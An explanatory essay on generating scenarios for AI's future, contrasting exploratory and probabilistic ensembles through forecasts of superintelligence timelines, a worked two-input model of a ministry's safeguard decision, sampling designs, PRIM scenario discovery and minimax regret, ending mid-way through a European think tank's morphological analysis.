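# Generating Scenarios for the Future of AI: Exploratory and Probabilistic Methods

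## Two reasons for producing many futures

Scenario generation produces a set of possible futures, as written stories or runs of a computer model, so that people can plan without relying on one forecast. Planners have long used it for defence, water supply, energy and climate, and analysts now apply it to artificial intelligence. They use two kinds of methods. Probabilistic methods sample futures in proportion to how likely somebody thinks they are. Exploratory methods cover a wide range of futures, with no claim about likelihood, to show where a plan fails. An analyst can run the same model for either purpose, and the two outputs can look identical but support different conclusions.

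A government preparing for AI systems more competent than any human expert may want to know when its safeguards, such as compulsory tests and a legal power to halt a training run, must be ready. Its advisers will not agree on the date. Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, introduces a conversation between Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, and the researcher Ege Erdil. Kokotajlo sees a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion (very rapid progress driven by AI doing AI research) will yield such systems before 2029. Erdil puts the chance at around 20%. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. The same month, Paul Christiano, head of the Alignment Research Center, estimated a one-in-three chance, if nothing slows development, of superintelligence able to overthrow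 the government within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

Forecasts differ partly because people are forecasting different things. Jason Lee's *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026) compares several forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and notes that the *State of AI Report 2026* predicts "AGI 2027" without defining it. The expert panel LEAP defines AGI as AI that beats the top tenth of experts on 90% of non-physical work at no more than five times the human cost, and its median date is 2050. Forecasts also change over time. AI Futures' *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports Kokotajlo's median for a narrower milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather dismiss all its human programmers than give up AI programming. That median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. A ministry that had planned around the first date would have had to shorten its schedule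 by more than a year.

A good recent record is not enough reason to rely on one forecaster. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters (people with strong records on geopolitical questions) and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts also underestimated it, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. This is a good reason to distrust the slower forecasts, but 18 months is a short test for a question whose answers run from 2027 to 2050, and a forecaster who was right about the recent pace could still be wrong about whether it will continue.

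Even if forecasters agreed on a median date, a government would still have to decide how much risk of being late to accept. If it finishes its safeguards on the median date, it accepts a 50% chance of being late. Whether that is acceptable depends on the stakes. Let C be the cost of having safeguards ready by 2029 and L the loss from being caught without them. Assume, for simplicity, that the safeguards would prevent the whole loss and that the government must build them now or never. If p is the probability that the systems arrive before 2029, building is worthwhile when pL exceeds C, or equivalently when L/C exceeds 1/p. At Erdil's 20%, the loss must be more than five times the cost. At 50%, the low end of Kokotajlo's estimate, it must be more than twice the cost. Their disagreement therefore changes the decision only if L is between roughly two and five times C. If L is a hundred times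 C, the government should build under either estimate, and Patel reports that both men agree on the need for a workable plan in either case. Here, the government most needs to know the size of L, which a forecast of dates doesn't provide.

*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) reaches a similar position from a different argument. It concludes that sound public governance cannot depend on one forecast of progress through 2030, and recommends controls that officials revise as evidence comes in.

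### Deep uncertainty

A life insurer does not know when a given customer will die, but it can price the policy from mortality tables covering millions of similar people. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight contrasted this kind of risk with uncertainty, by which he meant unknowns that numerical probabilities describe poorly. Most later work on such unknowns uses the definition of "deep uncertainty" in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, by three analysts at the policy research institute RAND (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003). They took the phrase from a talk on climate policy by the economist Kenneth Arrow but defined it themselves. Uncertainty is deep when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the right model of the system, the probabilities of the model's inputs, or the value of the outcomes.

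For AI, doubt about inputs concerns numbers, such as how fast the computing power available for training will grow. Doubt about the model, or structural uncertainty, concerns mechanisms. For example, AI systems that do AI research might set off self-reinforcing progress, or a shortage of computing power might hold them back. Two modellers who accept the same measurements can still disagree about the equation that connects them. Doubt about value concerns trade-offs. People disagree about how long a delay to useful medicines they would accept in exchange for a smaller chance of catastrophe, and better data on AI will not settle that.

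The words "or cannot agree" extend the definition to a government listening to both Kokotajlo and Erdil. Each of them has a probability to offer, so neither need feel deeply uncertain, but the government has no accepted way to choose between the two probabilities or to average them.

Lempert and colleagues grant that, in principle, anyone can assign subjective probabilities to anything. But they argue that people find it unnatural to express what they know as probabilities when dozens of uncertain quantities depend on one another, and that doing so is more useful late in an analysis, when only a few important uncertainties remain. (Climate researchers have disputed this point for years, as a later section describes.) Lempert and colleagues also concede a weakness in their own method. Software can vary a model's numbers automatically, but somebody usually has to write a new part of the model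 to vary its structure, so an ensemble, meaning the whole set of runs, can easily contain a million combinations of numbers but only one theory of how the world works.

### One picture, two meanings

If a chart showed a thousand possible curves for AI capability over the coming decades, and 300 of them crossed some danger line before 2030, most people would read it as a 30% chance of crossing that line before 2030.

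If the analyst drew the model's inputs at random from stated probability distributions, a procedure known as Monte Carlo simulation, the share of runs with a given outcome is the probability of that outcome according to those distributions and that model. Someone with other beliefs would get a different figure. If the analyst instead spread the inputs evenly over wide ranges to cover many cases, the share mostly reflects where the ranges end. Suppose a model's only input is the arrival date, spread evenly over the twenty years from the start of 2027. Three of those years fall before 2030, so arrival comes before 2030 in 15% of the runs. If the range were sixty years, the share would drop to 5% without any new evidence about AI.

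The exploratory chart is good for testing a different sort of claim, such as an official's claim that a plan will work however AI develops. One credible curve on which the plan fails is enough to refute that claim, and it hardly matters whether the chart has one such curve or 300. We learn almost nothing from a single curve in a probabilistic ensemble, because all the information is in the proportions.

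*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes an exploratory study of the 2005 plan of the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water agency in Southern California. RAND tested the plan against 200 combinations of assumptions about climate, the economy and the agency's own performance. In about 120 of them, the plan cost at least 20% more than its best-estimate cost. Nobody had shown that the 200 combinations matched the odds of the real future, so this result can't be read as a 60% chance of failure. The study was valuable because it identified the conditions under which the plan failed. Costs were high when rainfall fell by a tenth or more, the share of it reaching the aquifers fell by at least 3%, and climate change affected imported water more severely than expected, all at the same time. The agency could watch for that combination without knowing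 its probability.

A reader looking at a fan of curves has to ask where the ranges came from, how the analyst chose the runs, and what the analyst left out. Ranges may come from measurements, a survey of experts, or a modeller's preference for round numbers, and a fixed assumption is a range of zero width. One such assumption mattered a great deal in 2007, when the US Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack, and concluded that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money. The RAND team varied that payment from 0 to 100% of uninsured losses, along with 16 other inputs, and found that the guarantee saved taxpayers money over most of the range. Lempert and colleagues point out that almost any assumption other than zero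 would have reversed the two agencies' conclusion.

Readers can treat a share of runs as a probability only if the analyst explains how the runs were drawn and that method supports such a reading. Omissions are the hardest problem to spot because they do not appear on the chart, and they are seldom random. Bankes (1992), in *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis*, observed that modellers tend to represent in detail what they know how to model and ignore the rest, which biases the results in a consistent direction. In AI, the growth of computing power is easy to put into an equation, unlike the reaction of a frightened legislature.

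### How exploratory modelling began

Steven Bankes, also at RAND, wrote for the US Army as part of a project on what intelligence and electronic warfare contribute to the outcome of battles. He described a fictional combat simulation that the Joint Chiefs commission to guide their purchases. The best experts design it and include every factor that might matter. It grows to several million lines of code and needs hundreds of thousands of inputs, so its operators can run only a few cases. Critics then find that small changes in the inputs sometimes produce large changes in the result, which makes it harder to use the model to justify spending millions. The model proves too unwieldy to use, and work starts at once on its successor.

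Bankes blamed the lack of experimental checks, not the size of the models. Engineers had built very large programs to simulate airflow and nuclear explosions, some in old languages such as Fortran, and these worked extremely well. Engineers could check those predictions by experiment, but nobody can run experiments to test a model of combat in World War III. Where checking is impossible, he argued, a model run is a computational experiment that shows where a set of assumptions leads, not a prediction about the world. He therefore wanted analysts to build many small models instead of one enormous one, each for a particular question, and to look for conclusions that hold across all of them. No analyst can run every plausible model, so people have to judge which cases to try. The study produces an argument that people can inspect for themselves, with model runs supplying some of its steps.

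Bankes brought this to a wider audience in *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (1993), published in *Operations Research*. The paper contrasts exploratory modelling with "consolidative" modelling, which combines the known facts into one model and uses it as a substitute for the real system. An exploratory run shows "how the world would behave if the various guesses were correct". Ten years later, Bankes, Robert Lempert and Steven Popper applied the idea to sustainable development over the whole twenty-first century, using computers that were by then fast enough to produce thousands of futures. They called their ensemble a challenge set, meaning a collection of futures for stress-testing plans.

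### Robust decision making in outline

This work led to a procedure called robust decision making. A plan is robust if it performs reasonably well, compared with the alternatives, across a wide range of futures. In conventional analysis, analysts first make a prediction and then pick the best action for it. Lempert and colleagues describe their 2013 version as running that analysis backward. The analysts start with a proposed plan, test it in hundreds or thousands of futures, and search the results for the conditions that distinguish the futures where it fails. They then help the decision-makers revise the plan or weigh the drawbacks of revising it, and repeat the process.

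The 2003 study illustrates the cycle. Its first candidate, Slight Speed-Up, was a package of environmental policies that made pollution per unit of output fall one percentage point a year faster than it otherwise would. The team tested it in 121 futures that combined different rates of economic growth with different rates of decline in pollution per unit of output. They scored it by regret, which is how far a plan falls short of the best available plan for the same future (the arithmetic is in the next section). Slight Speed-Up came close to the best plan in almost every future on a measure of human development in rich countries. But when the team scored the same futures on a measure that included the whole world and its environment, it did very badly wherever the economy grew faster than pollution per unit of output fell.

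A much stronger package, Crash Effort, avoided most of those failures but wasted money in futures where the problem would largely have gone away on its own. No fixed package did well in every future, so the team switched to plans that set environmental milestones and adjusted policy each year to meet them. Further searching found futures where the first promising version failed, and the team added a limit on costs. The resulting plan, Safety Valve, did well in nearly all the futures.

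The team introduced probabilities only at that point, asking how likely the troublesome futures would have to be before a rival plan became the better choice. This is the same kind of calculation as the 1/p threshold for AI safeguards, and officials can then answer a much narrower question than "what will happen this century?"

The reliability of such a result depends on which futures and plans the analysts include. Lempert and colleagues reason that an argument true of every future in a sufficiently diverse ensemble will be true of the real one. That follows only if the ensemble contains something close to the real future, and nobody can check this in advance. Similarly, regret compares a plan only with the alternatives the analysts listed, so a poor plan can look robust if the list is poor. Lempert and colleagues offered the study as a demonstration of method and made no recommendations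 on environmental policy.

### Possible, plausible and probable

A future is possible if neither logic nor the laws of nature rule it out. A person judges it probable if they give it a high enough chance, and once they state that chance, other people can dispute it. Exploratory analysts call the futures they include in an ensemble "plausible", which is much harder to define.

A scenario can be plausible but unlikely. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who co-wrote that scenario, says the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail, and accepts that detail makes a story less likely to come true. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening given the ones before it, the whole story has about an 11% chance. Lifland thinks a specific hypothesis is worth working through anyway. He also says the scenario's overall timeline was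 close to Kokotajlo's median when the writing began, so the timeline reflected a belief about likelihood, although the specific plot did not.

Lempert and colleagues call a future plausible if it "cannot be refuted by any currently available information". Read strictly, this definition includes almost every possible future, but they were more selective in practice. The kinds of knowledge they list for narrowing an ensemble include physical and accounting laws, but also the judgement that economic growth averaged over the century is unlikely to exceed 4% a year. That is a judgement about probability, and it helps determine which futures an exploratory study contains. They could guard somewhat against arbitrary limits by comparing their ranges with what had actually happened in the United States, China, India, Brazil and Russia, whereas forecasters of superintelligence have no countries to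 use for comparison.

The RAND researchers say that no widely accepted standard exists for judging the programs that generate such futures. They advise erring towards including doubtful futures, because analysts can examine and reject a doubtful future if it turns out to decide the argument, but they can't examine one they excluded at the start. This seems right when searching for futures but is riskier when choosing a plan, since a plan can then lose to a rival because of a future that hardly anyone believes in. The researchers raise this problem themselves when discussing minimax regret, the rule of picking the plan whose worst regret is smallest, which can give too much weight to improbable disasters.

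Current evidence rules out neither superintelligence in 2027 nor AGI in 2050 or later, so an ensemble for the government's question about safeguards has to include both. The analysts have to decide whether it should also include a complete halt to AI progress next year, or a worldwide ban that every country obeys. Two careful teams could decide differently and so recommend different plans.

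## One small model of AI progress, sampled both ways

A model with two inputs is enough to work through both kinds of ensemble by hand. The model below is invented, and its numbers are chosen to keep the arithmetic easy and are not anyone's estimates.

Suppose AI systems can today handle tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours, and a ministry is worried about systems that could handle tasks of about 2,000 hours, roughly a year of full-time work. Seven doublings separate the two, because 16 × 2⁷ is 2,048. Let d be the number of months each doubling takes, and let g be the deployment lag, meaning the months between the first such system and its wide use. The number of months until wide use is then

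T = 7d + g

The ministry's safeguard takes 36 months to build on its ordinary schedule. Waiting here means keeping to that schedule and spending nothing extra, so it fails if T is below 36. With a lag of six months, T is 34 if doublings take four months, and the safeguard arrives two months late. If doublings take five months, T is 41 and the safeguard arrives in time.

An extra month per doubling adds seven months to T, while an extra month of lag adds only one. If a doubling takes longer than 36/7 months (about 5.14), waiting succeeds even with no lag. On a chart with d on the horizontal axis and g on the vertical axis, the failing combinations fill a triangle below the line 7d + g = 36. Choosing the runs differently doesn't move that line as long as the equation stays the same.

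### Choosing which combinations to run

For the exploratory version, suppose the analysts let d range from 2 to 12 months and g from 0 to 24. The possible combinations form a rectangle with an area of 10 × 24 = 240. The combinations that fail form a triangle inside it, about 3.14 wide and 22 high, with an area of about 34.6. If the runs cover the rectangle evenly, about 14% of them fail.

Geometry gives this answer only because the model is one line long. With a real simulation, analysts know the result only for the combinations they have run, so they need a sampling design, which is a rule for choosing which combinations to run.

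The most obvious design is a full grid, in which the analysts pick several values for each input and run every combination. Five values for each of the two inputs give 25 runs. If the analysts divide each range into five equal slices and use the middle of each slice (3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 for d), waiting fails in 3 of the 25 runs, or 12%. If they space the values evenly from one end of the range to the other (2, 4.5, 7, 9.5 and 12), it fails in 5 runs, or 20%. Neither figure is far from 14%, but they differ only because the analysts placed the grid points differently.

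Grids make it easy to see what each input does, because neighbouring runs differ in only one. A grid that includes the end values also tests combinations of extreme values, where plans often fail. But grids waste runs. The 25 runs here try only five doubling times, and if the lag had turned out not to matter, the analysts would in effect have run the same five cases five times each.

The waste makes a grid impractical when there are many inputs, because the number of runs is the number of values per input raised to the power of the number of inputs. With ten values each, two inputs need 100 runs, six need a million and ten need ten billion. At one second per run, ten billion runs take more than 300 years. RAND's study of terrorism insurance varied 17 inputs, and a grid with just five values for each would have needed about 763 billion runs.

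Monte Carlo simulation avoids this growth by drawing the inputs for each run at random. The accuracy of an estimated share depends on the number of runs, not the number of inputs. With 1,000 random runs, an estimate of the 14% share is typically off by about one percentage point, and it would be in a model with fifty inputs too. Halving that error takes four times as many runs.

Random draws also leave clusters and gaps, which matter most when each run is slow and the analysts have time for only a few. If they cut the range of d into five equal slices and draw five runs at random, the chance that every slice gets a run is 5!/5⁵, or just under 4%, so at least one fifth of the range will almost always go untested.

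### A Latin hypercube by hand

Latin hypercube sampling removes those gaps. For a five-run design, cut the range of d into five slices, each two months wide, and the range of g into five slices, each 4.8 months wide. Take one value from every slice. The usual method draws it at random from within the slice, but midpoints are easier to follow: 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 for d, and 2.4, 7.2, 12, 16.8 and 21.6 for g. Then shuffle the g values and pair them with the d values in order. One shuffle gives this design:

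| Run | d (months per doubling) | g (months of lag) | T (months) | Waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 12.0 | 33.0 | fails |
| 2 | 5 | 21.6 | 56.6 | works |
| 3 | 7 | 2.4 | 51.4 | works |
| 4 | 9 | 16.8 | 79.8 | works |
| 5 | 11 | 7.2 | 84.2 | works |

The five runs include five doubling times and five lags, as many of each as the 25-run grid, but they cover the combinations less well. Only run 1 has doublings fast enough for waiting to fail, and it fails only if the shuffle pairs it with one of the three shortest lags. The failure share is therefore either 20% or 0%, depending on the shuffle. An unlucky shuffle could also pair the shortest lag with the fastest doublings, the next shortest with the next fastest, and so on, leaving most of the rectangle empty. Analysts often generate several designs and keep one whose points are well spread.

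Latin hypercube sampling comes from reactor safety. In *A Comparison of Three Methods for Selecting Values of Input Variables* (2000; first published in 1979), McKay, Beckman and Conover tested it on a Los Alamos program that calculates the pressure in a water-filled pipe after it bursts. The program had four uncertain inputs. They made 16 runs with each sampling method, estimated the average pressure, and repeated this 50 times. The Latin hypercube estimates varied about a quarter as much as the random sampling estimates.

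They also proved that if the output always moves in one direction as any given input rises, a Latin hypercube estimate of a share is at least as precise as one from the same number of random runs. This result applies to the ministry's model because T rises with both d and g. It would not apply to a model in which faster progress first helped a plan and then hurt it.

McKay and colleagues define the slices by equal probability, which is the same as equal width only when every value in the range is equally likely. The slices can therefore also reflect someone's beliefs, with narrower slices where that person thinks the true value probably lies. If a report mentions a Latin hypercube, readers can tell how evenly the runs cover each input, but not whether the ensemble is exploratory or probabilistic. The analysis by McKay and colleagues also assumes that the inputs are independent. If rapid progress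 tends to go with short lags, a plain shuffle produces too many runs that combine rapid progress with a long lag. That does little harm when looking for failures, but it can badly distort a probability.

### Filling the gaps in order

Low-discrepancy sequences are lists of points that fill a space evenly without any random draws. Discrepancy measures the gap between a region's share of the points and its share of the space. When discrepancy is low, a box that fills 10% of the space holds close to 10% of the points, wherever the box is.

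A simple sequence for the ministry's model places d at 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8 and 5/8 of its range, and g at 1/3, 2/3, 1/9, 4/9 and 7/9 of its range. The first run has d = 7 and g = 8. Waiting fails in only one of these five runs, the fourth, where d = 3.25 and g is about 10.7. Analysts more often use Sobol sequences, which are based on repeated halving for every input.

These sequences are useful when analysts don't know in advance how many runs their budget will allow. They can stop early or add more runs, and the points will still cover the space fairly evenly, whereas a standard Latin hypercube needs a fixed number of runs from the start. With a few inputs and a reasonably smooth output, the error also shrinks faster than it does with random sampling. This advantage shrinks as inputs are added, because the points can form stripes and leave holes across some pairs of inputs until the number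 of runs is very large.

Whatever the sampling design, a fixed number of runs covers the space of possible inputs more thinly as the number of inputs grows. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (Torres Lahoz, Azevedo and colleagues, 2025), a study of whether more greenery would reduce stress in Copenhagen, measures this coverage as the k-th root of n, for n runs and k inputs. This is the number of values each input would take if the same number of runs formed a full grid. The paper cites a recommended minimum of between 1.5 and 3, which is a subjective judgement. For the ministry's model, which has two inputs, a thousand runs give a value of about 32. For a model with 17 inputs, a thousand runs give 1.5, and reaching 3 would take about 129 million runs.

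Analysts who mainly want to find the worst outcome may not need to sample the whole space evenly. *Exploratory modeling for analyzing coupled human-natural systems under uncertainty* (Moallemi, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes open exploration, which samples the whole space, from directed search, which uses an optimisation algorithm to look for particular outcomes. A search for the worst case here would move towards d = 2 and g = 0, where T is 14 months and the safeguard arrives 22 months late. The ministry would learn the size of its worst shortfall within these ranges, but not which other combinations produce a shortfall.

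### Fourteen per cent, 64 per cent and zero

Now suppose two analysts have different beliefs about the inputs. Analyst A thinks d is equally likely to be anywhere from 3 to 5 months and g anywhere from 0 to 12. Analyst B agrees about g but thinks d lies between 6 and 10. Each draws many runs from their own beliefs, treating the two inputs as independent.

Waiting fails in about 64% of A's runs. It fails in none of B's, because even B's fastest case takes 7 × 6 = 42 months before any lag. The failure condition is the same in both ensembles and in the exploratory one, where 14% of runs fail. The 64% and the 0% are probabilities according to A and B, while the 14% does not express anyone's belief. (Simulations of AI timelines, which a later section covers, work like A's and B's, with many more inputs.)

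The 14% depends on the scale used for d, even if we treat every combination of d and g as equally likely because we have no evidence about them, which is a real position in decision theory. A doubling time of 2 to 12 months is the same as a pace of 6 to 1 doublings a year. If the analysts spread their runs evenly over doublings per year instead of months per doubling, with the same limits and lags, waiting fails in about 44% of the runs. Ignorance about d gives no reason to prefer either scale, so anyone who picks one and reads the result as a probability has also picked a belief about d, usually without noticing.

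### Reweighting runs that already exist

A does not need new simulations. If the ministry already has 1,000 exploratory runs, A can weight each run by its probability density under A's beliefs divided by its density under the exploratory design. A's region, with d from 3 to 5 and g from 0 to 12, covers 24 of the 240 units of area, or a tenth of the space. A spreads all the probability evenly over that region, so every run inside it gets a weight of 10 and every run outside gets 0. If A's beliefs peaked in the middle of the region, the weights inside it would vary, but the method would be the same.

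About 100 of the 1,000 runs fall in A's region, and waiting fails in about 64 of them. The weighted share is 64 × 10 / 1,000, or 64%, as before. But A is now relying on only 100 runs, so with random sampling the estimate is typically off by about five percentage points, compared with one and a half if A had drawn all 1,000 runs from A's own beliefs.

The loss gets much worse with more inputs. If a model has ten inputs and an analyst's beliefs cover half the exploratory range of each, on average only one exploratory run in 1,024 will fit the analyst's beliefs about all ten.

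Reweighting also works only where runs exist. An analyst who expects doublings to take between one and two months would have no exploratory runs to reweight, and B could not use A's ensemble. This is a practical reason to start with wide ranges when several people will use the results.

Weights cannot correct the equation either. In T = 7d + g, all seven doublings take equally long. If each instead took 10% less time than the one before, perhaps because AI was speeding up AI research, the seven together would take about 5.2d months, where d is the length of the first doubling. With the same draws for d and g, the exploratory share rises from 14% to 26%, A's probability from 64% to 98%, and B's from 0% to about 4%. B's certainty that waiting would work depended on an equation B may never have thought about. The rest of this section uses the original equation.

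### Finding the conditions for failure

The ministry can get more from the exploratory runs than a count of failures. Scenario discovery looks for a short description of the futures in which a plan fails, such as "doublings take less than four months and the lag is under eight". On a chart, a description like this is a box, and analysts judge it by two ratios:

- Coverage is the number of failing runs in the box divided by the number of failing runs in the whole ensemble.
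- Density is the number of failing runs in the box divided by the number of all runs in the box.

A box with low coverage misses many failures, and one with low density includes many cases that aren't failures. *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery* (ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel, 2026) adds a third criterion from the earlier literature, that people must be able to understand the box. Nobody has a good measure of this. Analysts usually count the inputs mentioned in the box's description.

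Analysts usually find the box with the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), which Friedman and Fisher developed in *Bump hunting in high-dimensional data* (1999) as a general tool for finding regions where some outcome is unusually high. The analyst labels each run 1 if waiting fails and 0 if it works. PRIM starts with a box around the whole ensemble and considers a thin slice at the top and bottom of each input's range. It removes the slice whose removal leaves the highest share of failures in the box, then repeats the step on the smaller box. The method is "patient" because each cut removes only a small share of the remaining runs, often 5% or 10%, so an early mistake does less damage.

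With 10% slices and a very large ensemble, the ministry's first cut removes doubling times above 11 months, which loses no failures and raises the density from 14.4% to 16%. Removing the shortest doubling times instead would have lowered the density to about 7%. After eleven cuts, the upper limit on doubling time is about 5.1 months and the density is up to 46%, with almost every failure still in the box. Each later cut also loses some failures, as PRIM alternates between lowering the upper limits on the lag and the doubling time. After peeling, PRIM tries adding thin slices back, a step called pasting, in case the box became too tight.

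PRIM leaves the analyst with a series of boxes to choose from. Here are some boxes with convenient limits, along with the number of runs each would hold on average in an ensemble of 1,000:

| Box | Runs inside | Failing runs inside | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 1,000 | 144 | 14% | 100% |
| d below 5.14, any lag | 314 | 144 | 46% | 100% |
| d below 4.5, g below 12 | 125 | 108 | 87% | 75% |
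| d below 4, g below 8 | 67 | 67 | 100% | 46% |

Waiting always fails in the smallest box, so the ministry could use that box as an alarm. If officials measured doublings of under four months and expected a lag of under eight months, they would know the ordinary schedule was too slow. They could not treat the absence of an alarm as good news, because more than half of the failures lie outside the box. The box with d below 4.5 and g below 12 catches three quarters of the failures but gives a false alarm in about one run in eight.

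Further searching would not improve the smallest box much. The failing combinations form a right-angled triangle, and a box with sides parallel to the axes cannot follow its slanted edge. The largest such box that fits inside the triangle takes up exactly half of it, so no single box with a density of 100% can have coverage above 50%.

ter Horst and colleagues tested this weakness on artificial data where they knew the true shape. On a rectangle rotated by 45 degrees, with some noise around its edges, PRIM's box reached 79% coverage and 80% density. They compared it with an algorithm that can make slanted cuts, which ought to have done much better on a slanted shape. It reached 80% and 84%, but split the rectangle into two regions with complicated boundaries. They concluded that PRIM is still the algorithm of choice.

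That seems right for most policy models, where a slanted rule might combine economic growth, fuel prices and investment risk into one score that no official could interpret. The ministry's model is an exception because its exact rule, 7d + g below 36, has perfect density and coverage and simply means that AI arrives before the safeguard. When analysts see a natural combination like this, they should give it to the algorithm as an input.

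The same trade-off occurs in real applications, which have more inputs. EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a tutorial for widely used exploratory modelling software, runs PRIM on 882 cases, of which 89 are of interest. The first box holds 45 cases, all of interest, so its density is 100% and its coverage is 51%. These figures are close to those for the ministry's smallest box, but this box is defined by limits on six inputs, which is a lot for a minister to remember.

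Coverage and density are shares of runs, so they too depend on the sampling design. Under A's beliefs, the density of the box with d below 4.5 and g below 12 falls from 87% to about 78%, and its coverage rises from 75% to about 91%. The smallest box's density stays at 100% under any beliefs, because every combination inside it fails.

### Choosing a plan

The ministry has three options. It can wait, as before. It can build now, paying at once for a faster version of the safeguard that will be ready in time in every future considered here. Or it can build in stages, paying to start the slowest parts early and accepting some damage if AI arrives before the rest is ready. AI is "early" if T is below 36 and "late" otherwise. The table gives each plan's cost in arbitrary units, including any damage, and its regret, which is that cost minus the cost of the best plan for the same future.

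| Plan | Cost if early | Cost if late | Regret if early | Regret if late | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Wait | 10 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Build in stages | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

If AI is early, the best plan is to build now at a cost of 3, so waiting has a regret of 10 − 3 = 7. If AI is late, the best plan is to wait at no cost, so building now has a regret of 3. Building in stages has the smallest worst regret, so it is the minimax regret choice. This rule doesn't use probabilities, so the ministry can apply it even if A and B never agree.

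A ministry that does have a probability can compare expected costs. If p is the chance that AI is early, building now costs 3, while on average waiting costs 10p and building in stages costs 5p + (1 − p), or 1 + 4p. Waiting is cheaper than building in stages when p is below 1/6 (10p < 1 + 4p), and building in stages is cheaper than building now when p is below 1/2 (1 + 4p < 3). So the ministry should wait if p is below 1/6, build in stages if it is between 1/6 and 1/2, and build now if it is higher.

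B, whose p is zero, would wait. A, at 64%, would build now. An official who reads the exploratory 14% as a probability would also wait, because 14% is just below 1/6. On that reading, waiting costs 1.44 on average and stages cost 1.58, so the official has chosen by a small margin. If the analysts had stopped the range of d at 10 months instead of 12, the share would have been 18%, and the same official would have built in stages. Spreading the runs evenly over doublings per year would have led to stages too, at 44%. If A's beliefs are right, the mistake is expensive: waiting costs 6.4 on average, compared with 3 for building now. (A later section on water planning describes tests of whether sampling choices like these change real recommendations.)

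The thresholds are more useful than any single value of p because they show how much agreement the ministry needs. Suppose officials think either A or B is right, and give A a chance of w. Then p is 0.64w. They should wait if w is below about 26%, build now if it is above about 78%, and build in stages if it is in between. Two officials who put A's chances at 35% and 70% disagree seriously about AI, but both can support building in stages.

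Minimax regret doesn't require analysts to agree on p, but its result depends on which futures they include. Suppose they add a "very early" future, in which AI arrives so soon that the first stages are of little use. Building in stages then costs 9, while the other two plans cost the same as in the early case. The largest regret for stages rises from 2 to 6, so the rule favours building now instead, however far-fetched the very early future is. If the analysts instead left out every early future, as B would, the rule would favour waiting.

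The choice also depends on which plans are on the list, which is harder to defend. Suppose somebody proposes buying a complete safeguard from abroad for 8 units, and expects to earn back 7 of them by leasing it to other governments if AI is early. That plan costs 1 if AI is early and 8 if it is late. Its largest regret is 8, so the ministry would reject it under this rule. But it lowers the best available cost in the early case from 3 to 1, which raises the early regret of every other plan by 2. The largest regret for building in stages rises from 2 to 4, while for building now it stays at 3. The ministry would therefore switch from building in stages to building now because of a proposal it would reject. Comparing expected costs avoids this problem, since a new proposal doesn't change the existing plans' costs, but the ministry would again have to decide whose p to use.

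## Choosing a few AI scenarios from hundreds of combinations: two European examples

The ministry's model uses an equation to calculate a date from two numbers, but nobody has an equation for whether the United States and China will sign a treaty on AI. Analysts who want to include factors like that often use morphological analysis. They list the factors, write down the possible states of each, form every combination, and discard those they judge inconsistent. The Swiss astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed the method in the mid-twentieth century and used it, among other things, to list possible types of jet engine.

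A small example has three yes-or-no factors: whether AI can automate AI research, whether a worldwide treaty bans models above a certain size, and whether companies legally sell models above that size. These factors give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. The treaty and the legal sales can't coexist, so the two combinations containing both drop out and six remain. One incompatible pair rules out every combination that contains it, so nobody has to read all eight. This saves more work as the number of factors grows. Nine yes-or-no factors have 512 combinations but only 144 pairs of states to check (36 pairs of factors, with four pairings each).

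The incompatibility in this example follows from logic, but in real projects it is usually a matter of judgement. Two European organisations have published enough about their judgements for outsiders to check them.

### Nine yes-or-no questions

In July 2025, the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations published *The future of AI*, a set of five scenarios with two endings each. The Centre explains in a separate account of its method that its team began with 25 factors that could change major decisions about AI. The team then looked for factors as causally independent of one another as possible. It dropped some, such as a public backlash or a Chinese move against Taiwan, because they mainly act through other factors, and others, including job losses, because they are consequences. Nine remained, and the team turned each into a yes-or-no question.

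| Factor | The answer is yes if |
|---|---|
| Useful agents | AI reliably does well-defined tasks of more than five steps that are common in low-to-average paying jobs |
| Automated research | AI can speed up the whole of AI research at least threefold, whether or not anyone uses it to do so |
| Guardrails | Safeguards on closed models and biological design tools prevent large-scale misuse |
| Scalable alignment | A known method makes AI share its developer's goals even when humans can no longer judge its work |
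| Narrow US lead | The leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one |
| Clear front-runner | One developer is at least a year ahead of all its competitors |
| Powerful open models | Anyone can download a model trained with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations |
| US–China rivalry | Both governments have launched very large projects to outpace each other in AI |
| Safety agreement | At least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, bindingly restrict the most powerful or risky models |

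### Four exclusions, counted

The Centre discarded combinations that it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and published four exclusions. The table applies them one at a time. Their order affects the intermediate totals but not the final total.

| Excluded combination | The Centre's reason | Combinations left of 512 |
|---|---|---|
| No automated research, no scalable alignment | Misalignment matters less if AI is less capable | 384 |
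| US–China rivalry, no automated research | Governments would probably not race without self-reinforcing gains | 320 |
| Clear front-runner, narrow US lead, no safety agreement | The two leads contradict each other while companies run AI development | 280 |
| Powerful open models, no effective guardrails | The team wanted to concentrate on cases of misuse | 210 |

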